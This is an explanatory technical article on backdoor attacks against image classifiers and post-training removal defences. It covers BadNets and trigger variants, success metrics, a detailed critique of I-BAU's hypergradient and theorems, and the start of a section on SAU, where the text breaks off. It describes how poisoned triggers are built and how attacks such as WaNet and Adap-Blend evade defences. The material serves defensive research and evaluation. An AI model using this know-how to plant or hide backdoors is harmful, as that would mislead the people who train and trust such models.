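# Evaluating backdoor defences across attacks and architectures on a limited compute budget

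## Backdoor attacks, removal defences and how success is measured

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The poisoned model handles ordinary inputs about as well as a cleanly trained one, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. In an image classifier, that answer is a wrong label, called the target class. The attack is practical because people often train on data collected from strangers, pay someone else to do the training, or download a finished model and adapt it.

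Researchers have proposed many ways to remove a backdoor. They usually test a new one against a few attacks on a few datasets, because running every attack on every kind of model takes more computing power than most groups have. The conclusions that can be drawn from such a partial test depend first on how the attacks work, what resources the defender has, and how researchers measure success.

### One attack from start to finish

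Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave what became the standard demonstration. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a small neural network that read those digits with 99.5% accuracy. The attack went like this:

1. They chose a trigger, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no normal digit could set off the backdoor by accident.
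2. They picked training images at random, added the bright pixel to copies of them and gave the copies a wrong label. A picture of a 1 with a bright corner might now carry the label 5. The share of training examples that an attacker alters is the poisoning rate.
3. They trained the network on the original and altered images together, without changing its design. It learned to read digits as usual, and it also learned that a bright corner on a 1 means 5.
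4. At test time they put the pixel on a new image of a 1, and the network answered 5.

Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who checked such a network on clean held-out images would see nothing wrong. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The same method worked on US traffic signs, where a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The model also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

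### Eight attacks and how they differ

Later attackers mostly kept this method but changed the trigger to make it harder for people to notice or for defences to find. Eight attacks appear repeatedly in tests of defences.

- **BadNets** stamps a small fixed patch on the image.
- **Blended**, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into the first.
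- **SIG**, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a weak brightness ramp or wave pattern.
- **Refool**, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, overlays what looks like a reflection in a window pane.
- **The input-aware attack**, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image.
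- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly and adds no new content.
- **Narcissus**, from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, computes a faint pattern that makes any image look more like the target class to a network.
- **Adap-Blend**, from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), adjusts Blended so that poisoned and clean images look alike in the network's internal features, because some defences search for a gap between the two.

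| Attack | Trigger | Same trigger on every image? | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Visible | Yes | Changed |
| Blended | Faint | Yes | Changed |
| SIG | Faint | Yes | Kept |
| Refool | Natural-looking | No, drawn from a pool of reflections | Kept |
| Input-aware | Visible | No, made for each image | Changed |
| WaNet | Close to invisible | One warp, but it alters each image differently | Changed |
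| Narcissus | Faint | Yes | Kept |
| Adap-Blend | Faint | Not in training, where each image gets a random part of the trigger; the full trigger at test time | Changed on some, kept on others |

Visibility is the least settled of these properties. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under one protocol, classes Blended, SIG and Refool as invisible. But in the WaNet paper's inspection test, Nguyen and Tran found that images from each of these three attacks fooled viewers less than 3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for patched images and 38.6% for WaNet's. Visibility depends a lot on how strongly the attacker applies the trigger, and this setting can differ between two papers that both test "Blended".

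Whether the trigger stays the same matters more to a defence. If one pattern opens the backdoor on every image, a defender can hope to find it by searching for a single change that pushes all images towards one class. The input-aware attack makes this harder by using a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Nguyen and Tran put triggers made for one image onto another, and the model still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time. WaNet is an intermediate case. Its attacker uses one fixed warp throughout, yet Wu and colleagues class the trigger as specific to each sample, presumably because the same warp changes different pixels in different pictures. These two attacks also assume a more powerful attacker than the others in the table, one who runs the training rather than only adding bad data.

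Dirty-label attacks change the labels, and clean-label attacks leave them correct. Dirty-label examples are easy for the network to learn from. In a picture of a truck labelled "bird", only the trigger predicts the label, so the network has to use it. These examples are also easy for a person to spot, because the label looks like a mistake. In a clean-label attack, the altered picture labelled "bird" does show a bird, so the network can classify it without the trigger and is less likely to learn the trigger.

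Zeng and colleagues compared attacks with changed and correct labels by poisoning 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. BadNets succeeded on 88.12% of triggered test images with changed labels on the poisoned images, and on 2.60% with correct labels. Narcissus reached 97.36% with correct labels because its trigger resembles the target class. SIG also uses correct labels but needs many poisoned images. In MNIST tests by Barni and colleagues, it weakened quickly once the attacker altered less than a fifth of the target class's images.

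### Removing a backdoor after training

Before training, a defender can screen the dataset for suspicious examples. During training, they can watch for signs of poisoning, such as examples that the model learns unusually fast, and limit the influence of those examples. After training, they can inspect the model or try to repair it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% covered defences applied after training and 33% covered those applied during it.

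Defenders are worst placed when they must repair a model after training, because any backdoor is already in it. The defender has the model's weights and a small clean set of trusted, correctly labelled examples of the same kind as the training data. In CIFAR-10 tests the clean set is commonly 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images. The defender does not have the poisoned training data and does not know the trigger, the target class or whether the model has a backdoor.

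The obvious repair is fine-tuning, or training the model a little longer on the clean set. It sometimes works but can also do almost nothing. Gu and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they retrained the final layers of a poisoned US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger. A model originally trained on clean data and then retrained the same way lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added.

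Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested fine-tuning more systematically, on CIFAR-10 models with a 10% poisoning rate and a 5% clean set. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadNets from 93.79% to 1.70%, but with the same network and clean set it cut that of Blended only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Their explanation is that a poisoned model already classifies the clean examples correctly, so training on them again produces small corrections and hardly changes the weights. The choice of attacks matters because someone who had tested only BadNets would have concluded that fine-tuning works.

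Other repairs rely on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like inside a model. The first edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets out this assumption for each of nine defences. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger acts as a shortcut from other classes to the target class, and looks for that shortcut. Adversarial neuron pruning assumes that neurons tied to the backdoor are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, and removes them. Unlearning-based defences such as I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) search for input changes that act like a trigger, then retrain the model to ignore them. Attackers who know the assumption can design attacks to violate it, such as the input-aware attack and Adap-Blend.

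### Measuring success

Nearly every test measures two things. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high, while the defender wants to bring ASR close to zero without reducing clean accuracy.

ASR should exclude images that truly belong to the target class, as it does in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, because correct labels on those images would otherwise count as successful attacks. With ten equal classes, including them would add about ten points to the ASR of a model with no backdoor.

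A low ASR also does not show that the repaired model classifies triggered images correctly. Suppose the target class is "bird" and a triggered picture shows a truck. If the model answers "ship", the attack has failed but the classification is still wrong. Robust accuracy measures the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of images assigned to neither the target class nor the true class. Wu and colleagues found that the sum was close to 100% on CIFAR-10, but that most results fell well short on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. They attribute this to the number of classes.

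Researchers who propose attacks sometimes also report accuracy on clean images of the target class alone. Zeng and colleagues argue for this measure because a clean-label attack that alters too much of one class lowers the model's accuracy on that class, which could reveal the attack.

To rank defences by one number, Zhu and colleagues proposed the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

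Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1. A defence scores 1 if it cuts ASR from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy, and 0 if it cuts accuracy from 100% to zero without reducing ASR. If a hypothetical poisoned model has 93% clean accuracy and 99% ASR, a defence that lowers these to 90% and 9% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935, which seems fair. The formula works less well for worse defences. The first three rows below apply it to the same hypothetical model, and the last two are results that Zhu and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10.

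| Case | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 93% → 90% | 99% → 9% | 0.935 |
| Ruined model | 93% → 10% | 99% → 0% | 0.58 |
| Nothing done | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% | 0.50 |
| Anti-backdoor learning against SIG | 84.49% → 48.06% | 97.87% → 0% | 0.81 |
| Neural attention distillation against Blended | 93.44% → 92.09% | 97.71% → 55.04% | 0.71 |

The ruined model is no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, yet it scores higher than an untouched model. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so a reader who expects zero to mean "useless" will misread the scale. In the fourth row, anti-backdoor learning, which trains a new model while trying to isolate and unlearn poisoned examples, produced a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. It still outscored neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the model under the guidance of a second one and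 kept the accuracy but left the backdoor working on more than half of triggered images. Neither result is much use to a defender, and the two scores don't show that one defence failed on accuracy and the other on removing the backdoor.

The formula's highest possible score depends on how strong the attack was before the defence. A version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one had an initial ASR of only 74.42%, so even a perfect repair would score 0.87. An average over several attacks therefore combines scores with different maximums. The "max" terms also ignore changes in the unexpected direction, such as a rise in ASR. Neural Cleanse slightly raised the input-aware attack's ASR, from 98.35% to 98.98%, and scored exactly 0.50.

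No single score is enough, so a usable result includes clean accuracy and ASR before and after the defence, along with robust accuracy. DER can help readers scan a large table, provided the numbers used to calculate it are also reported.

### Who claims resistance

Defence papers claim that their methods remove backdoors, while attack papers claim that their backdoors survive defences. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), which introduced I-BAU, calls it the only defence that generalised across all eleven attacks tested. However, Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU is among the defences that cannot robustly mitigate the Narcissus attack. The Refool, WaNet and input-aware attack papers also report getting past defences of their day.

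Evaluations tend to overstate a defence when the attacks are weak, and an attack when the defences are badly run or too few. Nguyen and Tran wrote in 2021 that no existing algorithm could recognise or mitigate WaNet. In tests by Zhu and colleagues in 2023, plain fine-tuning cut WaNet's ASR from 98.90% to 1.26% with no loss of clean accuracy.

The input-aware attack has a similar history, probably because the original test left out part of the defence. Nguyen and Tran tested the attack against Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the remaining network. They describe removing neurons step by step, and concluded that mitigation was impossible. When Zhu and colleagues ran only the pruning step, ASR stayed at 99.90%, but adding the fine-tuning step reduced it to 10.95%.

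## How I-BAU removes a backdoor

Plain fine-tuning can fail because a poisoned model has few errors to correct on clean images. I-BAU first makes those images harder to classify by searching for one small change that, when added to all of them, makes the model do as badly as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the changed images correctly. The search is meant to find the trigger, or a change that acts like it.

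Neural Cleanse also finds a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, but it treats these as separate problems. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* combines both steps in one objective and proposes a new way to calculate the weight updates.

### One perturbation for every image

Let θ stand for the model's weights and δ for a perturbation, a grid of numbers the same size as an image. The defender has n clean images x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ. The average loss on the perturbed images is

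H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the model and L is the loss, a number that is near zero when the model confidently gives the correct label and grows as the model gets more wrong. I-BAU looks for the weights that solve a minimax problem:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ) ]

In the inner maximisation, the defender acts as the attacker and looks for the universal perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The perturbation's length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can be at most C, a limit the defender chooses. In the outer minimisation, the defender changes the weights to make this worst loss as small as possible.

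Because the defender doesn't know the target class, the objective only measures whether the model stops predicting the correct class. I-BAU therefore doesn't assume anything about how many classes the attacker targets, whereas Neural Cleanse and similar methods assume there are few.

The worst loss is useful if the defender can find it. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, the worst loss is never below the loss on unaltered images, so reducing it also protects accuracy on the clean set. It also limits how many images any allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, every misclassified image contributes at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the model has given the true class a probability of at most one half. If the true maximum of H were 0.07, no allowed perturbation could make the model misclassify more than about 10% of the clean set.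 A search that stops early finds a loss below the true maximum, which does not give this limit.

The objective resembles adversarial training, a standard way to make models resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

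Here the maximisation is inside the average, so every image gets its own perturbation, whereas in I-BAU it is outside and all images share one. A shared perturbation can never do more damage than separate ones of the same size, so protecting the model against it is a weaker requirement.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 in *Universal Adversarial Training*. They trained backdoor-free networks from scratch in several ways, then attacked each with a universal perturbation that changed every pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

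| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| One shared perturbation | 93.50% | 91.8% |

Training against a shared perturbation lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, compared with about eight for separate perturbations. In the first row, an unpoisoned network still misclassified nine images in ten when one faint pattern covered them all. The inner search can therefore succeed by finding an ordinary weakness instead of the backdoor. The objective does not distinguish between the two, so experiments are needed to show whether repairing such a weakness also removes the backdoor.

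### Why the obvious method is unstable

The simplest approach to the minimax problem is to alternate between computing a universal perturbation and fine-tuning the model on images that carry it. In the I-BAU paper, 20 runs of this method on a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with BadNets gave widely varying ASR. Within a single run, ASR fell overall, but slowly and erratically. On the same task, I-BAU cut ASR sharply in its first round, then reduced it more smoothly than the alternating method and kept slightly more clean accuracy.

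The I-BAU paper gives two reasons for the instability. One is the algorithm used to make the perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2017. It goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the model on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would. These additions can cancel one another, leaving a perturbation that fools the model on few images. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge.

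The other reason concerns the fine-tuning step. When people alternate like this, they treat the perturbation as fixed while they update the weights, although a different set of weights would have led to a different perturbation. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem. If δ* is the perturbation that maximises the loss, then

gradient of [ max over δ of H(δ, θ) ] = gradient of H(δ*, θ) with δ* held fixed

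The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Danskin's theorem lets the defender ignore how δ* changes with the weights, but only if δ* is the maximiser, which a short search on a neural network will not normally reach. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains the same warning for adversarial training in general, where an inner solution far from optimal can produce a misleading weight update.

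The formula above needs a unique maximiser but not a convex loss, so the I-BAU paper is too strict when it says the theorem holds only for convex losses. If two different perturbations are equally harmful, a weight update that weakens one may strengthen the other and so raise the worst loss. Latorre and colleagues, in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, built a counterexample of this kind to the version of the theorem that Mądry and colleagues had used. This problem can naturally arise in a model with several backdoors, and I-BAU's new update does not solve it because it corrects only for an unfinished search.

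A method can work without a theoretical justification. Latorre and colleagues found that standard adversarial training still beat their corrected version on common network designs, and they could not explain why. Shafahi and colleagues got the last row of the table above by alternating one step on the perturbation with one step on the weights, without any correction. They had the whole training set and 80,000 steps, which a defender with a small clean set doesn't have. Still, their success suggests that the 2017 algorithm may be largely responsible for the 20 erratic runs. The I-BAU comparison changed both that algorithm and the weight update, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Running I-BAU with the correction switched off would separate the two effects.

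### The hypergradient

Suppose the search has stopped at some perturbation. Call it δ(θ), because the same search on different weights would have stopped somewhere else. The loss there is ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ), which depends on the weights both directly and through the perturbation. The chain rule gives

∇ψ = ∇θH + Jᵀg

- **∇θH** is the direct gradient. It measures how the loss changes with the weights while δ stays fixed, and it is all that the alternating method uses.
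- **g** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
- **J** is the response Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of δ(θ) moves when each weight changes.

The product Jᵀg is the indirect gradient, and the whole sum is the hypergradient. Ordinary backpropagation computes ∇θH and g. J is harder to compute because, for CIFAR-10, it has 3,072 rows, one for each pixel value, and as many columns as the model has weights.

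The implicit function theorem gives a formula for J when the search has reached a stationary point, where g = 0. If g stays at zero as the weights change a little, then its total rate of change is zero as well:

AJ + B = 0, so J = −A⁻¹B

A is the curvature matrix, which describes how g changes as the perturbation changes. B describes how g changes as the weights change. Substituting this J into the hypergradient gives the quantity that I-BAU uses:

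∇ψ̃ = ∇θH − BᵀA⁻¹g

The formula for J is exact only where g = 0, and there the indirect gradient is zero. The correction therefore has an effect only when the search stops before g reaches 0, and the formula is then an approximation. The I-BAU paper justifies the approximation by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which still work with inaccurate curvature.

The vector −A⁻¹g is a Newton step, the standard estimate of how far δ still has to move to reach the stationary point. Multiplying it by Bᵀ estimates how much the direct gradient would change if δ moved that far. I-BAU's update therefore estimates the direct gradient at the stationary point, using a δ that has not yet reached it.

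Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) bound the error of this estimate in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*. If the unfinished solution is a distance e from the true one, the error of the direct gradient is at most proportional to e, and the error of the corrected gradient is at most proportional to e². With e = 0.1, ignoring constants, the errors are of order 0.1 and 0.01. The result also applies to maximisation. It requires a unique solution strictly inside the allowed region and an invertible A.

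Inverting A directly would be expensive, since for CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, entries. I-BAU never builds it. An iterative solver starts with v = 0 and repeats

v ← v + αAv + g

where α is a step size. The correction is then αBᵀv. Automatic differentiation can compute a product such as Av without writing out A, at roughly the cost of a few ordinary gradients. The I-BAU team used five repetitions. This is the fixed-point method analysed by Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation*, and I-BAU can also use a different solver, the conjugate gradient method. Both need only the final perturbation, not the path the search took to reach it, so memory use does not grow with the length of the search.

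### A worked example

A toy problem with one weight and a one-number perturbation shows the calculation. Let

H = θδ − δ²/2 + (θ − 1)²/2

and suppose the weight is currently θ = 2. The loss is highest at δ = θ = 2, but the search has stopped early at δ = 1.

1. The direct gradient is δ + (θ − 1) = 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The gradient with respect to the perturbation is g = θ − δ = 1. It isn't zero, so the search is unfinished.
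3. The curvature is A = −1 and the mixed derivative is B = 1, so the response Jacobian is J = −(1)/(−1) = 1. If the weight rises by one unit, the best perturbation rises by one unit.
4. The indirect gradient is 1 × 1 = 1, and the hypergradient is 2 + 1 = 3.

We can check this by substituting the true maximiser δ = θ into H. The fully maximised loss is θ²/2 + (θ − 1)²/2, and its gradient at θ = 2 is 2 + 1 = 3. The correction therefore gives the exact gradient even though the search was unfinished, because H is quadratic and its curvature is the same everywhere. On a neural network the curvature varies, so some error remains.

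The solver gets close to the solution quickly. With α = 0.5, the values of v over five repetitions are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The correction is half the last value, about 0.97, and the update is 2.97.

### The algorithm line by line

The defender starts with the poisoned weights θ₁ and the clean set, and chooses the norm bound C, the number of rounds K, the number of search steps T, and the step sizes α for the perturbation and β for the weights.

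1. Begin a round with the current weights θᵢ. The published pseudocode counts i from 1 to K − 1.
2. Set the perturbation δ to zero. Each round starts its search afresh. Shafahi and colleagues instead kept one perturbation and refined it throughout training.
3. Repeat the next two steps T times.
4. Move δ uphill: δ ← δ + αg. This raises the average loss over the clean images.
5. If δ has become longer than C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
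6. End the search.
7. Compute the hypergradient at the final δ, using the iterative solver for the correction.
8. Move the weights downhill: θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − β∇ψ̃. Start the next round, or return the weights if this was the last.

Anyone writing their own version should check the sign in step 7, because the pseudocode in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* adds BᵀA⁻¹g, whereas the paper's derivation subtracts it. In the toy problem, subtracting gives the correct value of 3, while adding gives 1, which is worse than making no correction.

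In the paper, K is the number of rounds. The official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, has separate options for the number of rounds and K, and its example command uses 3 rounds with K = 5. K in the code is probably the number of solver steps, since the paper uses five of them.

### How accurate the updates are

The paper's first theorem limits the gap between the update that I-BAU computes, ∇ψ̃, and the gradient at a fully solved inner problem, ∇ψ*:

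‖∇ψ̃ − ∇ψ*‖ ≤ (c₁ + c₂(1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q)) ρ(t) + c₃qᵗ

Here t is the number of steps that the search and the solver each take. ρ(t) measures how far the search still is from the solution after t steps, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on how smooth the loss is. Each step multiplies the remaining error by q, which lies between 0 and 1. As t grows, both terms go to zero. The theorem is a special case of a result by Grazzi and colleagues, with the constants rewritten for the backdoor problem.

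Whether five steps are enough depends on q. With the best step size, q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss in δ. Five steps then leave 3% of the solver's error if κ = 3, 37% if κ = 10 and 90% if κ = 100. The I-BAU paper does not report κ for any of its models.

A larger problem is that the theorem, as printed, requires H to be strongly convex in δ, meaning that the loss curves upwards like a bowl. A search for a maximum needs the loss to curve downwards, like a dome. The proof mixes the two cases. Its search step adds the gradient, as a maximisation should, but the derivative of that step has the sign for a minimisation. The sensible reading is that H should be strongly concave, and the theorem holds with that change.

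Neural networks don't meet the corrected assumption either. A strongly concave function has a single peak, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found many separate peaks in the loss, spread widely across the allowed region, with dips between them. They studied one perturbation per image, so the loss could behave differently for a shared perturbation, but there is no obvious reason why averaging over images would leave only one peak.

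The norm bound causes a different problem. The formula for J assumes that g = 0 when the search is complete. If the loss is still rising when δ reaches length C, the search ends at the edge of the allowed region, where g is not zero. At a true maximum on the edge, g points straight outwards. A small change in the weights can only slide δ along the edge, at right angles to g, so the true indirect gradient is zero. By Danskin's theorem, the direct gradient is already correct, so I-BAU's correction adds an error.

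The toy problem shows how large these errors can be. All three rows below use θ = 2 and δ = 1. The last row replaces −δ²/2 with +δ²/2, so the loss curves upwards.

| Toy problem | Correct gradient | Direct gradient only | Exact correction | Five solver steps, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dome, search unfinished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.97 |
| Dome, bound of 1 reached | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.97 |
| Bowl, bound of 1 reached | 2 | 2 | −1 | 21.8 |

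In the last row, the exact correction reverses the sign of the update because it estimates the gradient at the nearest stationary point, which for a bowl-shaped loss is the least harmful perturbation. Each step of the iterative solver multiplies its previous value by 1.5 instead of shrinking it, so more steps make the answer worse.

Grazzi and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. They trained a small model on 5,000 MNIST images, and its inner problem met the shrinking condition only if they enforced it. Every method of computing the hypergradient was stable when they did, but otherwise the two that use implicit differentiation, as I-BAU does, were unstable at all but a few learning rates. A method that differentiates through the whole search path was more stable, but it needs more memory. I-BAU does not enforce the condition. A defender can at least check whether the norm bound is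 active by comparing the length of δ with C at the end of each search.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the accuracy of a single update, not the result of repeated updates. The paper states that the solution converges if H is convex, but the proof covers only the gradient error. The outer problem optimises the weights of a neural network and has many local minima. Grazzi and colleagues note that a more precise hypergradient may make it easier to get stuck in a poor one.

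### From the clean set to new images

The other two theorems bound the probability that the repaired model misclassifies a new image carrying a perturbation δ, so they concern robust accuracy and not only ASR. The defender needs such a bound because the repair uses only a few thousand clean images, while the attacker will put the trigger on new ones.

For a linear classifier, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of clean set:

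error on new images ≤ R̂ + 2W₀(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

R̂ is the share of clean-set images that, with δ added, the model does not classify correctly with a margin of at least γ. W₀ is a limit on the size of the weights, and χ is a limit on the length of any input. The other two terms shrink as the clean set grows.

Robustness should carry over more easily with I-BAU than with adversarial training, because an attacker restricted to one perturbation for all images has much less freedom to exploit the difference between the clean set and new data. According to the I-BAU paper, the matching bound for a separate perturbation of each image contains an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that factor is about 55.

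The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1 can have a Euclidean length of up to about 55. With W₀ = 1, the paper's C of 10 and 2,500 clean images, the middle term is 2 × 65/50 = 2.6. An error probability can't exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on the error, and getting this term below 0.1 would take about 1.7 million clean images. Smaller weights would reduce the term as printed, but they would also reduce the margins, and a complete version of the bound would have to divide by γ.

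The neural-network version has the same structure with a more complicated middle part:

error on new images ≤ R̂ + 8/n + S × 48 ln(n)(‖X‖ + √n)√(ln(2W(W + n)))/(γn) + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

X is the matrix of clean images, W is the width of the widest layer, and S combines the sizes of all the weight matrices. The printed formula does not support the paper's conclusion that more clean images give better generalisation. S includes a limit on the first layer's weights, a₁ = a₀(1 + m₁√n C), where a₀ and m₁ depend only on that layer. This limit grows with √n. The fraction that multiplies S shrinks at about the same rate, so the two cancel, and the remaining logarithm makes the bound grow slowly with n.

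The growth comes from a step in the proof that treats the shared perturbation as extra weights in the first layer. The idea is good, but the proof writes the perturbation out once for each of the n clean images and so counts it n times. Writing it once would probably remove the growth, in which case the flaw is in the proof, not the claim.

The paper's measurements support the claim. It repairs a poisoned ResNet-18, a common image network, with clean sets of different sizes and compares the error on those images with the error on new ones. The gap was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000, averaged over five runs. The paper also compares three networks and reports a smaller gap in those with wider layers, which it describes as agreeing with the theorem. But the theorem's bound grows with W, so it is larger for wider networks, and the three networks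 differ in much more than width.

### Where a real attack falls outside the theorems

Both generalisation bounds start from R̂, the error on the clean set with a particular perturbation δ added. In a real attack, δ is the attacker's trigger, and the defender can't measure R̂ for a trigger nobody has found. A low R̂ for the perturbation the search found implies a low R̂ for the trigger only if the search found the worst perturbation available. The first theorem guarantees this only when the loss is concave in δ.

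The trigger may also be hard to reach by gradient search. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss peaks their search reached all had similar heights, which they took as a sign that a gradient-based attacker would not find much better ones. They noted that isolated peaks with much higher loss could still exist. Such a peak may hardly matter for ordinary adversarial examples, because an attacker who searches in the same way won't find it either. A backdoor attacker, however, built the peak during training and already knows where it is.

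The theorems also assume that the attacker adds the same δ to every image and that δ has length at most C. A small patch nearly fits these assumptions. A white 3 × 3 square on a black background changes 27 values by 1 each, so the change has length √27 ≈ 5.2, well under a bound of 10. The change is smaller on a light background, but adding 1 to those 27 values and clipping anything above 1 produces the same white square on every image. Blended also comes close, since the second picture contributes the same amount to every image and only the fading of the original varies.

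WaNet and the input-aware attack do not fit the theory, because the change they make differs from image to image. "Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient" reports that I-BAU worked against both in tests, but presents this as an observation that its theory does not yet explain. An attacker can also choose a trigger longer than C, and none of the theorems covers that case.

Finally, the bounds assume that the clean images are independent samples from the same source as the images the model will process in use. Five thousand images held back from a benchmark satisfy this almost by construction, but images that a defender collects to repair a downloaded model may not. If someone repaired a US traffic-sign model with Swedish signs, neither bound would apply to US signs, even if the worst loss on the Swedish signs fell to zero.

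## Later unlearning defences, for image classifiers and language models

Later researchers have tried to fix two problems with I-BAU. Its search may find an ordinary weakness instead of the backdoor, and its theory covers only triggers that change every image in the same way. Most successors still search for a harmful change in an inner step and repair the weights in an outer step, but they alter one or both steps.

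### Two predecessors

For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify clean images from all the other classes as that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the defender treats that patch as the trigger, stamps it on clean images and trains the model to label them correctly.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 95.03% to 1.27%, but Blended stayed at 99.92% and SIG at 98.27%. Clean accuracy on the Blended and SIG models did not change either, so Neural Cleanse probably found no suspicious patch and did not modify them. Its search favours small patches, while both of these triggers cover the whole image.

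Neural Attention Distillation tries to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned model on the clean set, then uses it as a teacher. The poisoned model trains on the same images, with a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. These maps show which parts of an image a layer responds to most. The method depends on the teacher having lost the backdoor, which fine-tuning does not guarantee. Wei and colleagues found that Blended's ASR was still 97.69% after this defence. It was 55.04% in the 2023 fine-tuning tests, which used the same poisoning rate and clean-set size.

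### SAU: unlearning only the shared examples

Wei and colleagues based Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) on the idea that most perturbed images that fool a model are unrelated to its backdoor. SAU gives each image its own perturbation, so the search can in principle cover triggers such as WaNet's. But ordinary adversarial training with separate perturbations lowers accuracy, and Wei and colleagues found that ASR fluctuated when they used it to repair models. SAU partly avoids these problems by ignoring many of the perturbed images.

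Suppose a clean picture shows a truck, and a perturbation makes the model under repair misclassify it. There are three cases, depending on how its answer compares with the original poisoned model's.

| Poisoned model's answer | Repaired model's answer | Does SAU unlearn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Bird | Yes, this is a shared adversarial example |
| Truck | Bird | No, it fools only the repaired model |
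| Bird | Ship | No, it fools the two models differently |

If the trigger made the poisoned model answer "bird", the attack works after repair only if the repaired model also answers "bird". So every triggered image that still succeeds is a shared example, as long as the search is allowed to make changes as large as the trigger's. This gives SAU a tighter upper bound on ASR than ordinary adversarial training has.

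A round of SAU has these steps:

1. Search for a perturbation of each clean image, using five gradient steps and changing no pixel value by more than 0.2. The search raises the classification loss of both models. It also pushes their predicted probabilities together, with a weight 100 times larger.
2. Look up the poisoned model's answer for the perturbed image. If the answer is correct, the image adds nothing to the unlearning loss.
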